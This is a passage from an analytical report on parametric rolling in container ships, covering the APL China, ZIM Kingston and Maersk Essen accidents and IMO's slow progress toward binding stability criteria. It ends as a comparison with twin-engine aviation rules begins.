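d²φ/dt² + ωₙ²(1 + C cos ωt)φ = 0.

Here φ is the roll angle, ωₙ is the ship's natural roll frequency, ω is the frequency at which it meets the waves, and C is the fraction by which GM rises and falls. This is a Mathieu equation. Its right-hand side is zero, whereas the equation for ordinary rolling in waves from the side has a term there for the push of the waves. With zero there, a perfectly upright ship stays upright, but if ω is close to 2ωₙ and C is large enough, the slightest lean will grow.

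The water's resistance to rolling, called roll damping, sets the threshold. Let ζ be the damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop the ship oscillating altogether. When ω is exactly 2ωₙ, a standard approximation multiplies the roll angle in each cycle by

e^(2π(C/4 − ζ)).

With C = 0.4 and ζ = 0.025, values chosen only for illustration, the roll angle grows by a factor of 1.6 per cycle, so a lean of 3 degrees reaches about 32 degrees after five cycles. If C is below 4ζ, which is 0.1 here, the rolling dies away. In reality the growth eventually stops, because damping increases as the ship rolls faster and the righting lever doesn't keep growing in proportion to the angle.

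The ship in the 1998 accident had a natural roll period of 25.7 seconds, so the danger was greatest when it met a wave every 12.9 seconds or so. How often a ship meets waves depends on its speed. In deep water the time between encounters is approximately

T_E = 3T² / (3T + V cos α),

where T is the wave period in seconds, V is the ship's speed in knots and α is the angle between the ship's course and the direction the waves come from, which is zero for waves from dead ahead. At the height of the storm T was 15.4 seconds. At 25 knots, the ship's design speed, it would have met a wave every 10.0 seconds, and at 16 knots every 11.4 seconds. At about 9 knots the interval is 12.9 seconds, half the roll period.

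With C = 0.4, the equation gives growing rolls for any interval from about 11.7 to 14.4 seconds, which in those waves means any speed from about 3 to 14 knots. This speed range is wide enough that a captain who slows down to ease the pounding of heavy seas from ahead can enter it and stay in it.

### The APL China

In late October 1998 the container ship APL China was crossing the North Pacific from Kaohsiung, Taiwan, to Seattle. France and colleagues identify it only as a C11, a class of second-generation post-Panamax ships 262 metres long and 40 metres wide. A weather-routing service had sent the ship south to avoid bad weather, but two depressions behind it merged, deepened explosively and moved further east than forecast. The storm caught up with the ship on 26 October. For much of the next twelve hours, mostly in darkness, the master reduced speed and tried to keep the bow into the waves.

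A later reconstruction from weather models and satellite data put the significant wave height (the average height of the highest third of waves) at 13.4 metres during the worst period. The officers reported extreme pitching and rolls of 35 to 40 degrees to each side, and the master later called the ship "absolutely out of control". By morning, about a third of the almost 1,300 containers on deck had gone overboard and another third were damaged. It was the largest container casualty until then.

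Hundreds of claims followed in a New York court, and the research grew out of the expert investigations for that case. The lead author worked for a law firm. The officers' estimates alone would be weak evidence, because the parties had a great deal of money at stake and the officers were recalling a terrifying night.

The model tests are much stronger evidence. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, ran a self-propelled model of the ship in waves based on the reconstruction. In one test in regular waves, the model pitched for some time with almost no roll. Then a small disturbance, probably a rudder movement, tipped it slightly, and within five cycles it was rolling to more than 30 degrees. It pitched twice for every roll, and its bow was always down when it leaned furthest. In a test that imitated the storm, the largest roll was about 40 degrees after an allowance for the wind, consistent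 with the officers' reports.

The model rolled much further at lower speed. With enough power for 16 knots in calm water, it averaged about 10 knots in steep, irregular seas and rolled to 17 degrees at most. With enough power for only 11 knots, it averaged about 5 knots and rolled to 34 degrees. Slowing down reduces the damping and changes the encounter period, so the master's decision to slow down in heavy weather, though sensible, probably made the rolling worse.

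The tests also explain the lost cargo. Designers of container lashings usually assumed that the heaviest rolling would come in waves from the side and the heaviest pitching in waves from ahead, so they checked the lashings against each separately. Parametric rolling in head seas produces both at once. The C11's lashing calculations allowed for a roll of 23.9 degrees. When France and colleagues put the motions from the model test into the same calculations, the tension on the corner posts of a typical stack near the stern rose from 75 to 124 per cent of their breaking strength, so even stacks that the crew had loaded correctly could be expected to collapse.

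Nobody had tested the design for this motion in head seas. Before construction, models of the C11 and its predecessor, the C10, had run into waves up to 8 metres high at 15 knots or more and had rolled by no more than 7 degrees. The GM was 0.9 metres in those tests but about 2 metres in the storm. If the weight was distributed in much the same way, a GM of 0.9 metres gives a roll period of about 38 seconds. The main form of parametric rolling occurs when a ship meets waves at intervals of about half its roll period, in this case 19 seconds. A ship moving into 15-second waves meets them less than 15 seconds apart, so the tests were very unlikely to trigger it, even if the hull was susceptible.

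The still-water criteria are also flawed for this hazard because they treat more stability as safer. The APL China's GM was about thirteen times the required minimum. A larger GM helps by making a given change in stability proportionally smaller, but it also shortens the roll period, and here it made the period short enough for waves from ahead to set off the rolling.

Specialists recognised the hazard of parametric rolling before the accident, but the people who designed and approved container ships recognised it afterwards. Researchers had worked out the theory for waves from ahead and astern by 1959, after several accidents to fishing vessels and small coasters in following seas. In 1987 engineers calculated that the C10 could roll parametrically to between 30 and 35 degrees in following seas. Tank tests published in 1994 and 1998 produced large rolls in head seas for naval supply ships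 and cruise ships. France and colleagues report that designers still didn't regard the head-sea form as a practical concern.

### Guidance in 1995 and 2007

IMO had also mentioned the hazard before the accident. Its *Guidance to the master for avoiding dangerous situations* (MSC/Circ.707, 1995) deals with following and quartering seas (waves from astern or diagonally from behind). One sentence in its description of parametric rolling says that this can also happen in head and bow seas. But the circular's procedures apply only to waves within 45 degrees of the stern, so a captain heading into a storm would have found no instructions there.

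The circular shows its origins in another way as well. It recommends timing the ship's roll in calm water, but offers a formula for a rough estimate:

T_R = 2cB / √GM, with c = 0.373 + 0.023(B/d) − 0.043(L/100).

T_R is the roll period in seconds, and B, d and L are the ship's breadth, draught and length in metres. For the APL China the formula gives about 19 seconds, but the true period was 25.7 seconds. The estimate would make the danger seem to lie where the ship met a wave every 9.5 seconds, which in 15.4-second waves from ahead requires a speed of nearly 29 knots. Anyone who relied on it could have concluded that the ship could not go fast enough to roll parametrically in that storm.

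When the IMO committee approved the guidance in 1995, it also decided to review it later, "in particular with respect to large ships". In 2001 France and colleagues recommended extending the guidance to head seas. They also wanted captains to have diagrams of safe and unsafe speeds and headings for their own ships, and designers to consider the problem when shaping new hulls.

The revised guidance appeared on 11 January 2007 as MSC.1/Circ.1228, more than eight years after the accident. The British Maritime and Coastguard Agency reprinted it in *Navigation Safety*. The guidance covers parametric rolling in waves from any direction, including how heavy pitching in head seas can add to the changes in stability as a modern ship's flared bow and stern plunge into the water and rise out again. The master should choose a course and speed that keep the encounter interval away from both the natural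 roll period and half of it. The revision removed the formula for estimating the roll period, and the master should instead observe the roll in calm water.

This is good advice, but difficult to follow. The circular gives no width for the danger zone around half the roll period, and the width depends on the hull. IMO warned that general guidance for all merchant ships might be too restrictive for some and too generous for others. To work out a safe speed, the master also needs to know the direction and period of the waves. On the APL China, the officers faced confused seas at night, with a broken wind gauge and nobody willing to leave the bridge. They could still have timed the pitching with a stopwatch to find how often they were meeting waves, but predicting the effect of a change of course would have been harder.

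After IMO publishes guidance, governments still have to pass it on to captains. In Britain, the MCA did so in a 2009 notice, issued after a large wave struck two officers of a container ship in the South China Sea in 2008, one of whom died.

### Interim criteria in 2020

In December 2008, almost two years after the new guidance, IMO adopted the International Code on Intact Stability, 2008. ("Intact" distinguishes it from rules about ships with flooded compartments.) The Code made the existing core stability criteria mandatory. IMO's own notes describe these as prescriptive rules developed from data collected in the middle of the twentieth century. Ten years after the APL China accident, the mandatory criteria were still-water tests fitted largely to small ships, and governments had added no test for parametric rolling. The decision was defensible, because a mandatory minimum is better than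 a recommended one and nobody yet had an agreed test for the newer hazard.

Work on such a test was under way, and IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2010) lists "new generation intact stability criteria" as a separate item. The sub-committee agreed a full set of guidelines in February 2020, and the Maritime Safety Committee approved them that November. The work had taken more than two decades, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee, 102nd session (MSC 102), 4-11 November 2020 (virtual session)* (2020). IMO issued the guidelines in December as MSC.1/Circ.1627, titled interim guidelines on the second generation intact stability criteria.

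The guidelines cover five ways in which waves can endanger an undamaged ship: parametric rolling, loss of stability on a wave crest, surf-riding that ends in a sudden uncontrolled turn, rolling without power in waves from the side, and accelerations violent enough to injure people or damage cargo. For each, a designer can use three levels of assessment. The first is a short calculation with a large safety margin. A ship that fails it can go on to the second, which accounts for many different waves and how often ships meet them. The third, direct stability assessment, simulates the ship's motion in irregular seas with software that the user has validated against model tests. Each level takes more work than the one before but is less likely to reject a safe ship.

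The first-level test for parametric rolling follows closely from the Mathieu equation. The designer calculates how far GM rises and falls as a wave of the ship's own length passes along the hull, and divides this by the still-water GM. This ratio serves as C. A ship with a rounded hull and no bilge keels (long fins along the hull that resist rolling) passes if the ratio is 0.17 or less, and bilge keels raise the limit. By the approximation given earlier, a limit of 0.17 corresponds to damping of about 4 per cent.

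If a ship fails all three levels, the owner can adopt operational measures instead of redesigning it. Operational limitations confine the ship to certain areas, seasons or wave heights. Ship-specific operational guidance tells the captain which combinations of speed and heading to avoid in each sea state with a given load. This guidance is close to what France and colleagues had asked for in 2001. It improves considerably on the 2007 circular because it uses danger zones calculated for the actual hull, but it still relies on the captain to act correctly in a storm.

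This took so long partly because the calculation is harder. A still-water check requires the shape of the hull and the position of the weights. Parametric rolling also depends on speed, heading, wave height and damping, and the simpler computer programs that designers used in the 1990s couldn't predict it because they ignored the shape of the hull above the waterline. IMO's *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 7), 3-7 February 2020* (2020) credits advanced computer technology with making the new criteria possible.

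Computing power can't be the whole explanation, because two more advanced programs had already reproduced the APL China's motion by 2001. It was probably harder to turn such programs into a test with one agreed answer. One of the two predicted a roll of 42 degrees in conditions where the scale model rolled to about 34, and the other matched the model well only after the researchers had adjusted its damping to fit tank measurements. There was no agreement on simpler matters either. Two classification societies, the private bodies that set technical rules for ships and inspect them, used container-lashing formulas that gave maximum roll angles of 23.8 and 17.7 degrees for the same ship.

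Cost may also have mattered. France and colleagues warned that building lashings strong enough for parametric rolling in head seas would have "major economic implications", and recommended avoiding the motion through hull design. But the flared bow and wide stern that cause the problem also provide the deck space that owners want. It is hard to tell how much cost, rather than technical difficulty, slowed IMO's work.

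Agreeing on one answer remained difficult after the guidelines were published. In *Implementation of the IMO Second Generation Intact Stability Guidelines*, Marlantes, Kim and Hurt (2021) drew on two attempts to apply the guidelines and discussed their technical and theoretical ambiguities. If the criteria had been binding, such an ambiguity might have let a ship pass in one country and fail in another, which is a good argument for a trial period. IMO later issued explanatory notes to the interim guidelines as MSC.1/Circ.1652.

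### Where the criteria stood in October 2026

According to *IMO Second Generation Intact Stability Criteria* (Petacco and Gualeni, 2020), the interim criteria are not mandatory, but IMO encourages people to apply them to assess their consistency and validity. Governments are to use them alongside the mandatory criteria and report their experience. The World Shipping Council's *Experiences gained on the use of the Interim guidelines* refers to one such report, with calculations for the Maersk Essen, which lost 750 containers in January 2021.

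The Maritime Safety Committee held its 111th session, MSC 111, in May 2026. The lists of circulars and resolutions in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contain no revision of the interim criteria and no amendment to the 2008 Code. The next session, MSC 112, is due in December 2026, according to *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)* by the classification society DNV. The committee is unlikely to make the criteria binding then, because it normally approves a draft amendment at one session and adopts it at a later one, and the draft amendments attached to the May report include none to the 2008 Code.

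The Code may instead change for a different type of ship, those propelled or assisted by wind. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* describes a work plan that includes possible revisions to the Code for these ships and interim guidelines for their safety.

| Date | Event | Time from the APL China accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Resolution A.167 recommends still-water criteria for ships under 100 metres | 30 years before |
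| About 1988 | First post-Panamax container ships enter service | 10 years before |
| October 1995 | MSC/Circ.707: guidance for following and quartering seas | 3 years before |
| October 1998 | APL China accident | – |
| January 2007 | MSC.1/Circ.1228: guidance extended to head seas | 8 years 2 months |
| December 2008 | 2008 Code adopted, with the older criteria | 10 years 1 month |
| December 2020 | MSC.1/Circ.1627: interim criteria | 22 years 1 month |
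| October 2026 | Interim criteria still not binding | Nearly 28 years |

If the accident marks recognition of the hazard, recognition came about ten years after entry into use, and guidance followed a little over eight years later. By October 2026, 19 years and 9 months after the guidance, there were still no binding criteria, and even interim criteria had taken nearly 14 years to appear. A stricter reading could date recognition to the 1995 circular, since IMO had by then written that parametric rolling could occur in head seas. That would put recognition about seven years after entry into use and guidance just over eleven years after recognition.

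In the worked example on early and late rules, the authority dropped or replaced its guidance as soon as it knew whether the flaw existed. Model tests had settled that question for at least one class of container ship by 2001, but regulators still had to write a stability test that every government could accept. The example didn't include any time for that step.

### Plastic structures and ships without crews

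Interim texts are common at IMO. The Maritime Safety Committee's May 2026 session alone produced six with "interim" in their titles, mostly on hydrogen, ammonia and other new fuels. One covers fibre-reinforced plastic, which is lighter than steel but burns, whereas IMO's fire rules generally assume that a ship's structure is steel or something equivalent. Interim guidelines on this plastic first appeared in 2017 as MSC.1/Circ.1574. A sub-committee finalised a revision in January 2026 and the committee approved it in May, but IMO still calls the guidelines interim after nine years, so it can fix a text's faults without bringing the text any closer to being binding.

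IMO has taken a different approach to ships steered by computer or operated from shore. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* reports that the same session adopted the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code, which is goal-based and initially non-mandatory. Under the road map IMO had agreed before the session, a period of gathering experience would follow, and a mandatory code would enter into force in 2032.

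Unlike the interim stability criteria, IMO's code for autonomous ships was written while very few such ships were in service, and it came with a date set in advance for the binding version. That date makes it possible to judge whether governments are late. But the committee revised the road map at the session that adopted the code, and it is too early to know whether the dates will hold. The writers of the code also had much less operating experience than the people who worked on parametric rolling. Some of their assumptions about autonomous ships may look as dated in thirty years as the 1995 formula for the roll period does now.

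### How far one history can be trusted

The container ship case shows that a proven hazard does not always lead quickly to a binding rule, but one case can't show how long regulators usually take. The APL China case is well documented because the loss was enormous and ended in court, where the parties had reason to pay for expert investigations. A hazard that designers removed without publicity, or that a regulator dealt with in a year, would have left far fewer records, so regulators' responses in the best-documented cases are likely to be slower than average.

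One case is also not enough to separate the causes of the delay. After the Titanic sank, killing some 1,500 people, one government published draft lifeboat rules in less than five months. With container ships, the APL China lost cargo, many governments had to agree, and a stability test was far harder to write than a rule for counting people and seats. Any of these differences could explain most of the gap between five months and 28 years.

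It is also uncertain how much harm the delay has done. That depends on how many accidents the guidance prevented, how many more a binding test would have prevented, and whether designers changed their hulls without being told to. A decade without accidents would prove little, because dangerous seas are rare. In the climate records that France and colleagues consulted, seas as bad as those the APL China met had a frequency of no more than 0.1 per cent for that part of the Pacific in October, so a ship could sail for years before anyone found out it was vulnerable.

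## Accident tests of the ship guidance and criteria

It is hard to measure how much harm the guidance on parametric rolling has prevented, because a ship that avoids a dangerous sea leaves no accident report. But when a ship has rolled violently, investigators can check whether the guidance or the interim criteria would have given a warning. They have done this for two accidents in 2021. Most of the guidance would not have given a warning for the first. For the second, two computer programs produced opposite results under the same criterion.

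### The ZIM Kingston

In October 2021 the ZIM Kingston, a container ship 260 metres long, reached the coast of British Columbia about three days before it was due to pick up its pilot for Vancouver. The master had heard that no anchorage was free, so he stopped the engine in the open sea over La Perouse Bank with the bow towards the waves, let the ship drift north for a few hours, and then motored back to the start. Other container ships were waiting nearby. On the first drift the ZIM Kingston rolled no more than 10 degrees. An anchorage became available shortly after five in the afternoon on 21 October, but the master stayed where he was because the ship was riding better than he had expected. At about half past ten that night it rolled heavily for a minute and a half, reaching 36 degrees, and 109 containers went overboard. A day and a half later a damaged container of mining chemicals caught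 fire, and the fire burned for five days.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M21P0297*, released in July 2024, describes wave basin tests of a 1:50 scale model that the National Research Council Canada ran for the board. In 38 of 114 successful runs, the model rolled more than 20 degrees, and the largest roll was 48 degrees. The largest rolls came in waves from ahead and astern, and waves from the side had little effect. When the model drifted almost head-on into waves 5.6 metres high with a period of 13.5 seconds, it repeatedly rolled as much as 35 degrees, close to how far the ship had rolled. Even in this one sea state, the rolling took from 2 to 12.5 minutes to begin.

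The board then ran seven scenarios through each set of guidance. Four assumed a stationary ship heading into the wind and used the forecast the ship had received the day before. The other three represented the moment of the accident and covered a range of possible waves, because the nearest weather buoy was about 60 kilometres away. In the table, "yes" means the guidance indicated a risk of parametric rolling.

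| Scenario | Wave height and period | Documents on board | IMO circular (2007) | TopTier notice | TopTier estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, 21 October, 05:00 | 3.1 m, 9 s | No | No | No | No |
| Forecast, 21 October, 17:00 | 4.8 m, 11 s | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forecast, 22 October, 05:00 | 5.3 m, 11 s | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forecast, 22 October, 17:00 | 5.5 m, 13 s | No | No | No | No |
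| Accident, longest waves | 5.6 m, 13.5 s | No | No | Yes | No |
| Accident, middle case | 5.3 m, 11.6 s | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accident, shortest waves | 4.6 m, 9 s | No | No | No | Yes |

The documents on board were a manual from the ship's manager, Danaos, and a 2005 booklet by DNV. The manual warned of waves arriving at intervals equal to the ship's roll period or twice that period. The main danger is at half the roll period, so an officer who followed the manual would have been watching for waves at the wrong intervals. The manual also described the waves as "fairly large", without giving a figure. The booklet gave the correct timing, but its criterion required waves higher than about 4 per cent of the ship's length. For the ZIM Kingston that meant 10.4 metres, nearly twice the height of the waves that night.

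The IMO circular's passage on groups of high waves from astern, which uses the same 4 per cent figure, gave no warning in any scenario. The circular's only warning came from its separate paragraph on encounter intervals, which sets no tolerance, so the board had to use its own judgement. A ship drifting with the waves at 2.7 knots would have met them roughly every 14.4, 12.5 or 9.9 seconds in the three accident scenarios, according to the encounter period formula given earlier. Whether a captain saw any danger could therefore depend on a tolerance of a second or two.

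TopTier is an industry project begun in May 2021 by MARIN, the Dutch institute that tested the APL China model. It produced a notice to mariners with a flow chart, and a spreadsheet that estimates the risk of rolling. The notice allows a margin of three seconds either side of half the roll period. It was the only guidance that flagged the 13.5-second waves, which had reproduced the accident in the basin. It missed all four forecasts because its method covers only waves from astern. It presumably applied to the accident because the ship, though facing the waves, was drifting backwards with them. The spreadsheet also covers waves from nearly ahead, and it flagged the two forecasts with waves from 45 degrees off the bow. Its wider coverage explains these extra warnings, but not why it missed the 13.5-second waves.

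The board concluded that the risk was identifiable from some of the guidance generally available to the industry. This overstates what the guidance available in October 2021 could show, because the TopTier tools came out in early 2022. Of the material the board tested, only one paragraph of the circular could have warned the master at the time, and only if he had assumed the right waves and the right tolerance. That paragraph gave no warning when applied to the forecast, which he had while there was still time to plan.

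The model also rolled parametrically in waves with a significant height of only 2.6 metres, a quarter of the booklet's figure. The board criticises the IMO circular for treating parametric rolling as a heavy-weather problem, which is a little harsh because the circular mentions that small waves from ahead can cause severe rolling. But its title refers to "adverse weather", so a captain in moderate seas has no obvious reason to consult it.

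### The Maersk Essen

The Maersk Essen, a much larger container ship, was sailing from Xiamen to Los Angeles on 16 January 2021 with waves coming diagonally from behind. At about six in the morning it rolled 15 degrees to each side and then steadied. The chief officer thought little of it because the ship occasionally rolled more heavily than usual. Two hours later it rolled 15 degrees again, and after three minutes it began a two-minute series of growing rolls. Crew members counted 732 containers missing, and the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's *MAERSK ESSEN* page gives 750. The Board's *Marine accident report on MAERSK ESSEN's loss of cargo* (2022) gives a total of 689 after the damaged cargo was unloaded in Mexico.

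Denmark and the World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, tested whether the Maersk Essen, as loaded on the day of its accident, would have passed IMO's interim criteria. They used the second-level check for parametric rolling. For each sea state in a standard table, the designer calculates how far the ship would roll, then adds up the frequencies of the sea states in which it would roll more than 25 degrees. The ship passes if the total is small enough. The Maersk Essen passed when the check was run in the design software NAPA, but failed in a program from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society.

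The NAPA calculation solves an equation for rolling alone, while the ABS program simulates all six motions of a ship and is closer to a third-level assessment. The simpler levels are supposed to be more cautious, so they should not miss a danger that the more detailed program finds. If a designer can pass a vulnerable ship at the second level and stop there, nobody will run the better simulation. Denmark and the Council asked IMO to consider a comprehensive review of the guidelines.

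They also questioned the wave data. The standard table comes mainly from the North Atlantic, but the Maersk Essen met swells of 6 to 8 metres with periods of 15 to 18 seconds in the Pacific. Such long waves carry little weight in the table, so a ship that rolls badly in them can still pass. Because the criterion accepts some risk in rare seas, one accident can't prove a pass wrong, and the disagreement between the programs is the more serious finding.

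The interim criterion of 25 degrees would also count a roll of 24 degrees as safe, although it would overload the container lashings on both the Maersk Essen and the ZIM Kingston. The Maersk Essen's loading program allowed for a roll of 19.18 degrees, beyond which the forces on the lashings exceed their safe working load. Lashings typically break at about twice that load, so they may hold for a while beyond the limit. The ZIM Kingston's loading program assumed a roll of 19.91 degrees, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the lashing forces would exceed breaking strength from about 27 degrees.

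Whether that is a fault depends on what the criteria are for. Denmark and the World Shipping Council asked IMO to say whether the guidelines should prevent the loss of deck cargo or only the loss of the ship. In their view, a large container ship probably can't capsize from parametric rolling without first losing much of its deck cargo, and losing that weight from high up makes it more stable. If so, a criterion based on capsizing would miss the accidents these ships actually have, because they hardly ever capsize this way. They proposed using the lashing limits as the threshold. This would be stricter on container ships, which makes the proposal more convincing coming from the lines' own association. IMO's definition of a stability failure doesn't settle the matter, because it covers both rolls that could endanger cargo and rolls that could capsize the ship. In June 2023, IMO assigned the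 prevention of container losses to a different sub-committee, with a target date of 2025.

The interim guidelines test for each danger separately, so they may also miss accidents in which two dangers combine. Stefan Krüger of the Technical University of Hamburg investigated the accident independently and concluded that the ship had lost stability on wave crests and rolled parametrically at the same time. In NAPA, the ship passed the test for loss of stability with a metacentric height of 1.0 metres and failed it with 0.5 metres.

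Even the size of the roll is uncertain. Denmark and the Council give more than 30 degrees, citing the ship's voyage data recorder, but Finland's draft paper for IMO (2025) gives a measured roll of 26 degrees. Both figures are far above the lashing limit, but 26 degrees is barely above the 25-degree threshold.

### A simpler calculation for the bridge

The Finnish paper summarises a method that Ruponen, Altintas and colleagues published in Ocean Engineering in 2025. The interim guidelines let an owner give the crew simplified operational guidance based on any simple, cautious estimate that is shown to be safer than the design check, but they include few instructions for making such an estimate. The second-level check can't be used unchanged because it doesn't identify which headings a captain should avoid in a particular sea.

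Ruponen and colleagues extended the check to do this. Their method replaces the irregular sea with a single regular wave as long as the ship, and adjusts its height and timing for wave direction and ship speed. The program calculates beforehand how the righting lever changes as a crest moves along the hull. It then solves the roll equation for each combination of speed and heading and plots the results on a circular chart that officers can read on the bridge.

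One test applied the simplified method to the Maersk Essen accident. The ship's hull form isn't public, so the test used a similar standard research hull and the roll period of 42.8 seconds from the accident investigation. The simplified method gave a maximum roll of 24.7 degrees, while a full simulation of all six ship motions gave 24.2 degrees as the largest roll in 15 hours. Both methods identified waves from astern and diagonally from behind as high-risk, which matches the accident.

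This is good agreement for a calculation quick enough for use on board. Ruponen and colleagues also compared the method with model tests in waves from ahead and astern. But both programs used the same substitute hull, so their agreement on the accident doesn't show that either is right about the actual ship. The roll period also came from the investigation, whereas officers would have to estimate it. According to Finland's paper, the formula in IMO's current stability code suits large ships less well than a newer Japanese one. The method ignores the direct push of waves from the side, and the work has concentrated on large container ships.

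The calculated roll of 24.7 degrees is just below the interim criterion's threshold, so the criterion would rate this substitute hull as safe in the sea where the real ship lost hundreds of containers. A chart that coloured only rolls above 25 degrees as dangerous would also show that sea as safe, but one based on the lashing limit would not.

Researchers disagree about how much simplification is acceptable. *Operational guidance from perspective of SGISC* (Polo and Grin, 2024) describes MARIN's preference for simulations carefully tuned to model tests. This approach costs more for each design. Yano, Hirayama and colleagues (2019) used radar to measure the waves around a passenger and vehicle ferry and estimated its roll with the simplified method in IMO's draft criteria. The estimates agreed reasonably well with the measured roll. Radar could at least spare officers from judging the sea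 by eye.

### Six accidents with similar gaps

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also compared six earlier accidents and marked whether each involved inadequate information and tools, procedures, or training and awareness. The container losses in the table below come from the investigations of each accident, except the Svendborg Maersk figure, which is from gCaptain, a shipping news site.

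| Ship and year | Containers lost | Inadequate information and tools | Inadequate procedures | Inadequate training and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APL China, 1998 | About 400 | No | Yes | Yes |
| P&O Nedlloyd Genoa, 2006 | 27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Svendborg Maersk, 2014 | 517 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CMA CGM G. Washington, 2018 | 137 | No | Yes | Yes |
| ONE Apus, 2020 | 1,841 | Yes | No | Yes |
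| Maersk Essen, 2021 | 689 | Yes | Yes | No |

Procedures and training were each inadequate in five of the six accidents, and information or tools in four. The pattern is suggestive, but the entries are rough. For example, they show no gap in information for the APL China, even though its officers had no instructions for parametric rolling in waves from ahead. It is also uncertain whether all six ships rolled parametrically. Danish investigators couldn't establish that the Svendborg Maersk did, and British investigators thought the sea around the P&O Nedlloyd Genoa had probably not been steady enough for that.

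The CMA CGM G. Washington had a system on board that combined forecasts with measurements of the ship's motion. One of its displays showed a 100 per cent risk of parametric rolling on the evening before the ship's accident and again when the ship rolled 20 degrees. The officers were looking at a different display because they didn't fully understand what the system could do. Better guidance would not have helped them unless someone had also taught them where to find it.

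The master of the ONE Apus had a chart that marked waves from 30 to 60 degrees off the stern as dangerous, but it was drawn for a ship 289 metres long and his was about 364. Late on 30 November 2020, with the ship rolling, he tried to follow the chart and altered course to about 140 degrees, which brought the swell close to the danger zone. The ship rolled about 20 degrees and containers collapsed. He then turned to about 120 degrees, which put the swell inside the zone. The rolling eased for a while, and he judged it safe to carry on. More than an hour later the ship rolled to between 25 and 27 degrees and lost more cargo. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Marine Accident Investigation Report* (2024) attributes the mistake to darkness, because he couldn't see where the swell was coming from.

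The Genoa's master was more worried about the bow slamming into the waves. He turned further into the swell, slowed down and took on ballast, which together brought the ship closer to the conditions for parametric rolling.

The Maersk Essen's crew had some training, but the company's procedure mainly explained how to react once the rolling had begun. After the accident, the ship's weather-routing company reported that its software rated the risk as high for the voyage. The software was based entirely on the 2007 circular, so with definite limits and good data the circular can be more useful than the ZIM Kingston exercise suggests. It is unclear whether the routing company ran the analysis during the voyage or afterwards, but its messages to the ship had contained nothing specific about parametric rolling.

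### From a warning to an accident avoided

In the earlier worked example, g was the share of harm that guidance prevents. These accidents suggest that g depends on three steps. The guidance has to give a warning in the dangerous conditions, the officers have to receive it and act on it in time, and their change of course or speed has to work. If each step succeeds half the time once the previous one has succeeded, g is ½ × ½ × ½, or one-eighth, at which the guidance in the example only just covered its own cost. For g to reach three-quarters, where the guidance did as well as a binding rule, each step would have to succeed about 91 per cent of the time.

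The ZIM Kingston exercise tests only the first step, and under easy conditions. The board's analysts had time, the ship's data and the knowledge that it had rolled, whereas the master had to judge the waves himself, sometimes in darkness. He had never calculated the risk of parametric rolling, which the international training curriculum for container-ship officers doesn't cover. In its instructions to him, the charterer also put a high priority on saving fuel and warned that it would challenge reluctance to follow orders, even when the reason was safety. Such terms are standard in the industry, and the board couldn't tell whether they affected his decisions.

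None of these results measure false alarms either. A tool that always warned of danger would have scored seven out of seven on the ZIM Kingston's scenarios. Even a single result can be hard to interpret. The estimator warned of danger for five in the afternoon on 21 October, when the ship was riding comfortably. The warning was false for that hour, but a master who heeded it might have taken the anchorage that came free a few minutes later. Five other container ships, between 275 and 349 metres long, were waiting in the same area that day. They evidently kept their cargo, since the only other container loss the Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists off Canada's west coast between 2014 and 2024 happened in 2016. Running the tools on those ships too would have given a first indication of how often the tools give false alarms.

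False alarms matter because captains stop heeding a tool that sends them off course every week. In a passage reprinted by Maritime Cyprus, the Danish investigators concluded that the conditions that set off the Maersk Essen's rolling were not rare for that type of ship in that part of the Pacific. If so, an accurate warning might appear on many voyages that would have ended safely anyway. According to MARIN's *Operational Guidance Parametric Roll* (2024), it is difficult to predict when the rolling will start and what angle it will reach. Simulating whole voyages with the guidance in force is one way to estimate how much it would disrupt them. Bulian and Orlandi (2022) describe a 2017 study by Hashimoto and colleagues that did this for a container ship, using limits based on the second-level check.

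The accidents that guidance has prevented are the hardest to count. Galeazzi, Blanke and colleagues (2015), in *Parametric Roll Resonance Monitoring using Signal-based Detection*, believe that training has helped ships escape most of the severe consequences, but note that accidents continue. Their opinion is informed and may well be right, but it isn't a measured rate. The seven accidents described here were selected because guidance failed, so they can't show how often it succeeds. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Parametric rolling* fact sheet, people generally don't report parametric rolling unless it has serious consequences. The Maersk Essen's first 15-degree rolls would probably have gone unreported if nothing worse had happened that morning.

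Better records may eventually help researchers find ships that began to roll parametrically and escaped. The ZIM Kingston's inclinometer showed only the largest roll, with no time or date. In June 2023 IMO amended its safety convention to require electronic inclinometers, which record the roll continuously, on container ships and bulk carriers of 3,000 gross tonnage and above built from 1 January 2026. The requirement doesn't extend to the thousands of ships already in service.

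## Aircraft and automated cars: three other routes to a rule

In the 1980s, airlines had to follow American guidance to fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans, because an older rule otherwise prohibited the flights. That guidance worked almost like a binding rule for more than twenty years, whereas a ship's captain can ignore IMO's guidance on parametric rolling and still put to sea. Regulators used other instruments for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries and for self-driving cars, with less success.

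### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

The older rule, from 1953, kept aircraft with fewer than four engines within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could hold with one engine stopped. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, traces the limit to the failure rate of piston engines, which averaged one failure every 4,000 hours in 1952. More powerful piston engines failed more often, so four smaller ones were safer than two large ones. Twin-engine aircraft of the time lacked the range to cross an ocean, so the limit placed little burden on airlines.

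This reasoning did not hold for jet engines, which had fewer moving parts and did not become less reliable as they grew more powerful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, exempted three-engine jets from the limit in the 1960s but kept it for twin-engine aircraft. Air France received its first Airbus A300, a wide-bodied twin, in 1974, and from 1976 airlines flew A300s across the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean under a looser international recommendation of 90 minutes. The 60-minute limit required too much of new aircraft, unlike the lifeboat table, which had required too little of new ships. In its proposal for the eventual rule, the FAA (2003) acknowledged that reliable twins had "changed the underlying premise" of the restriction.

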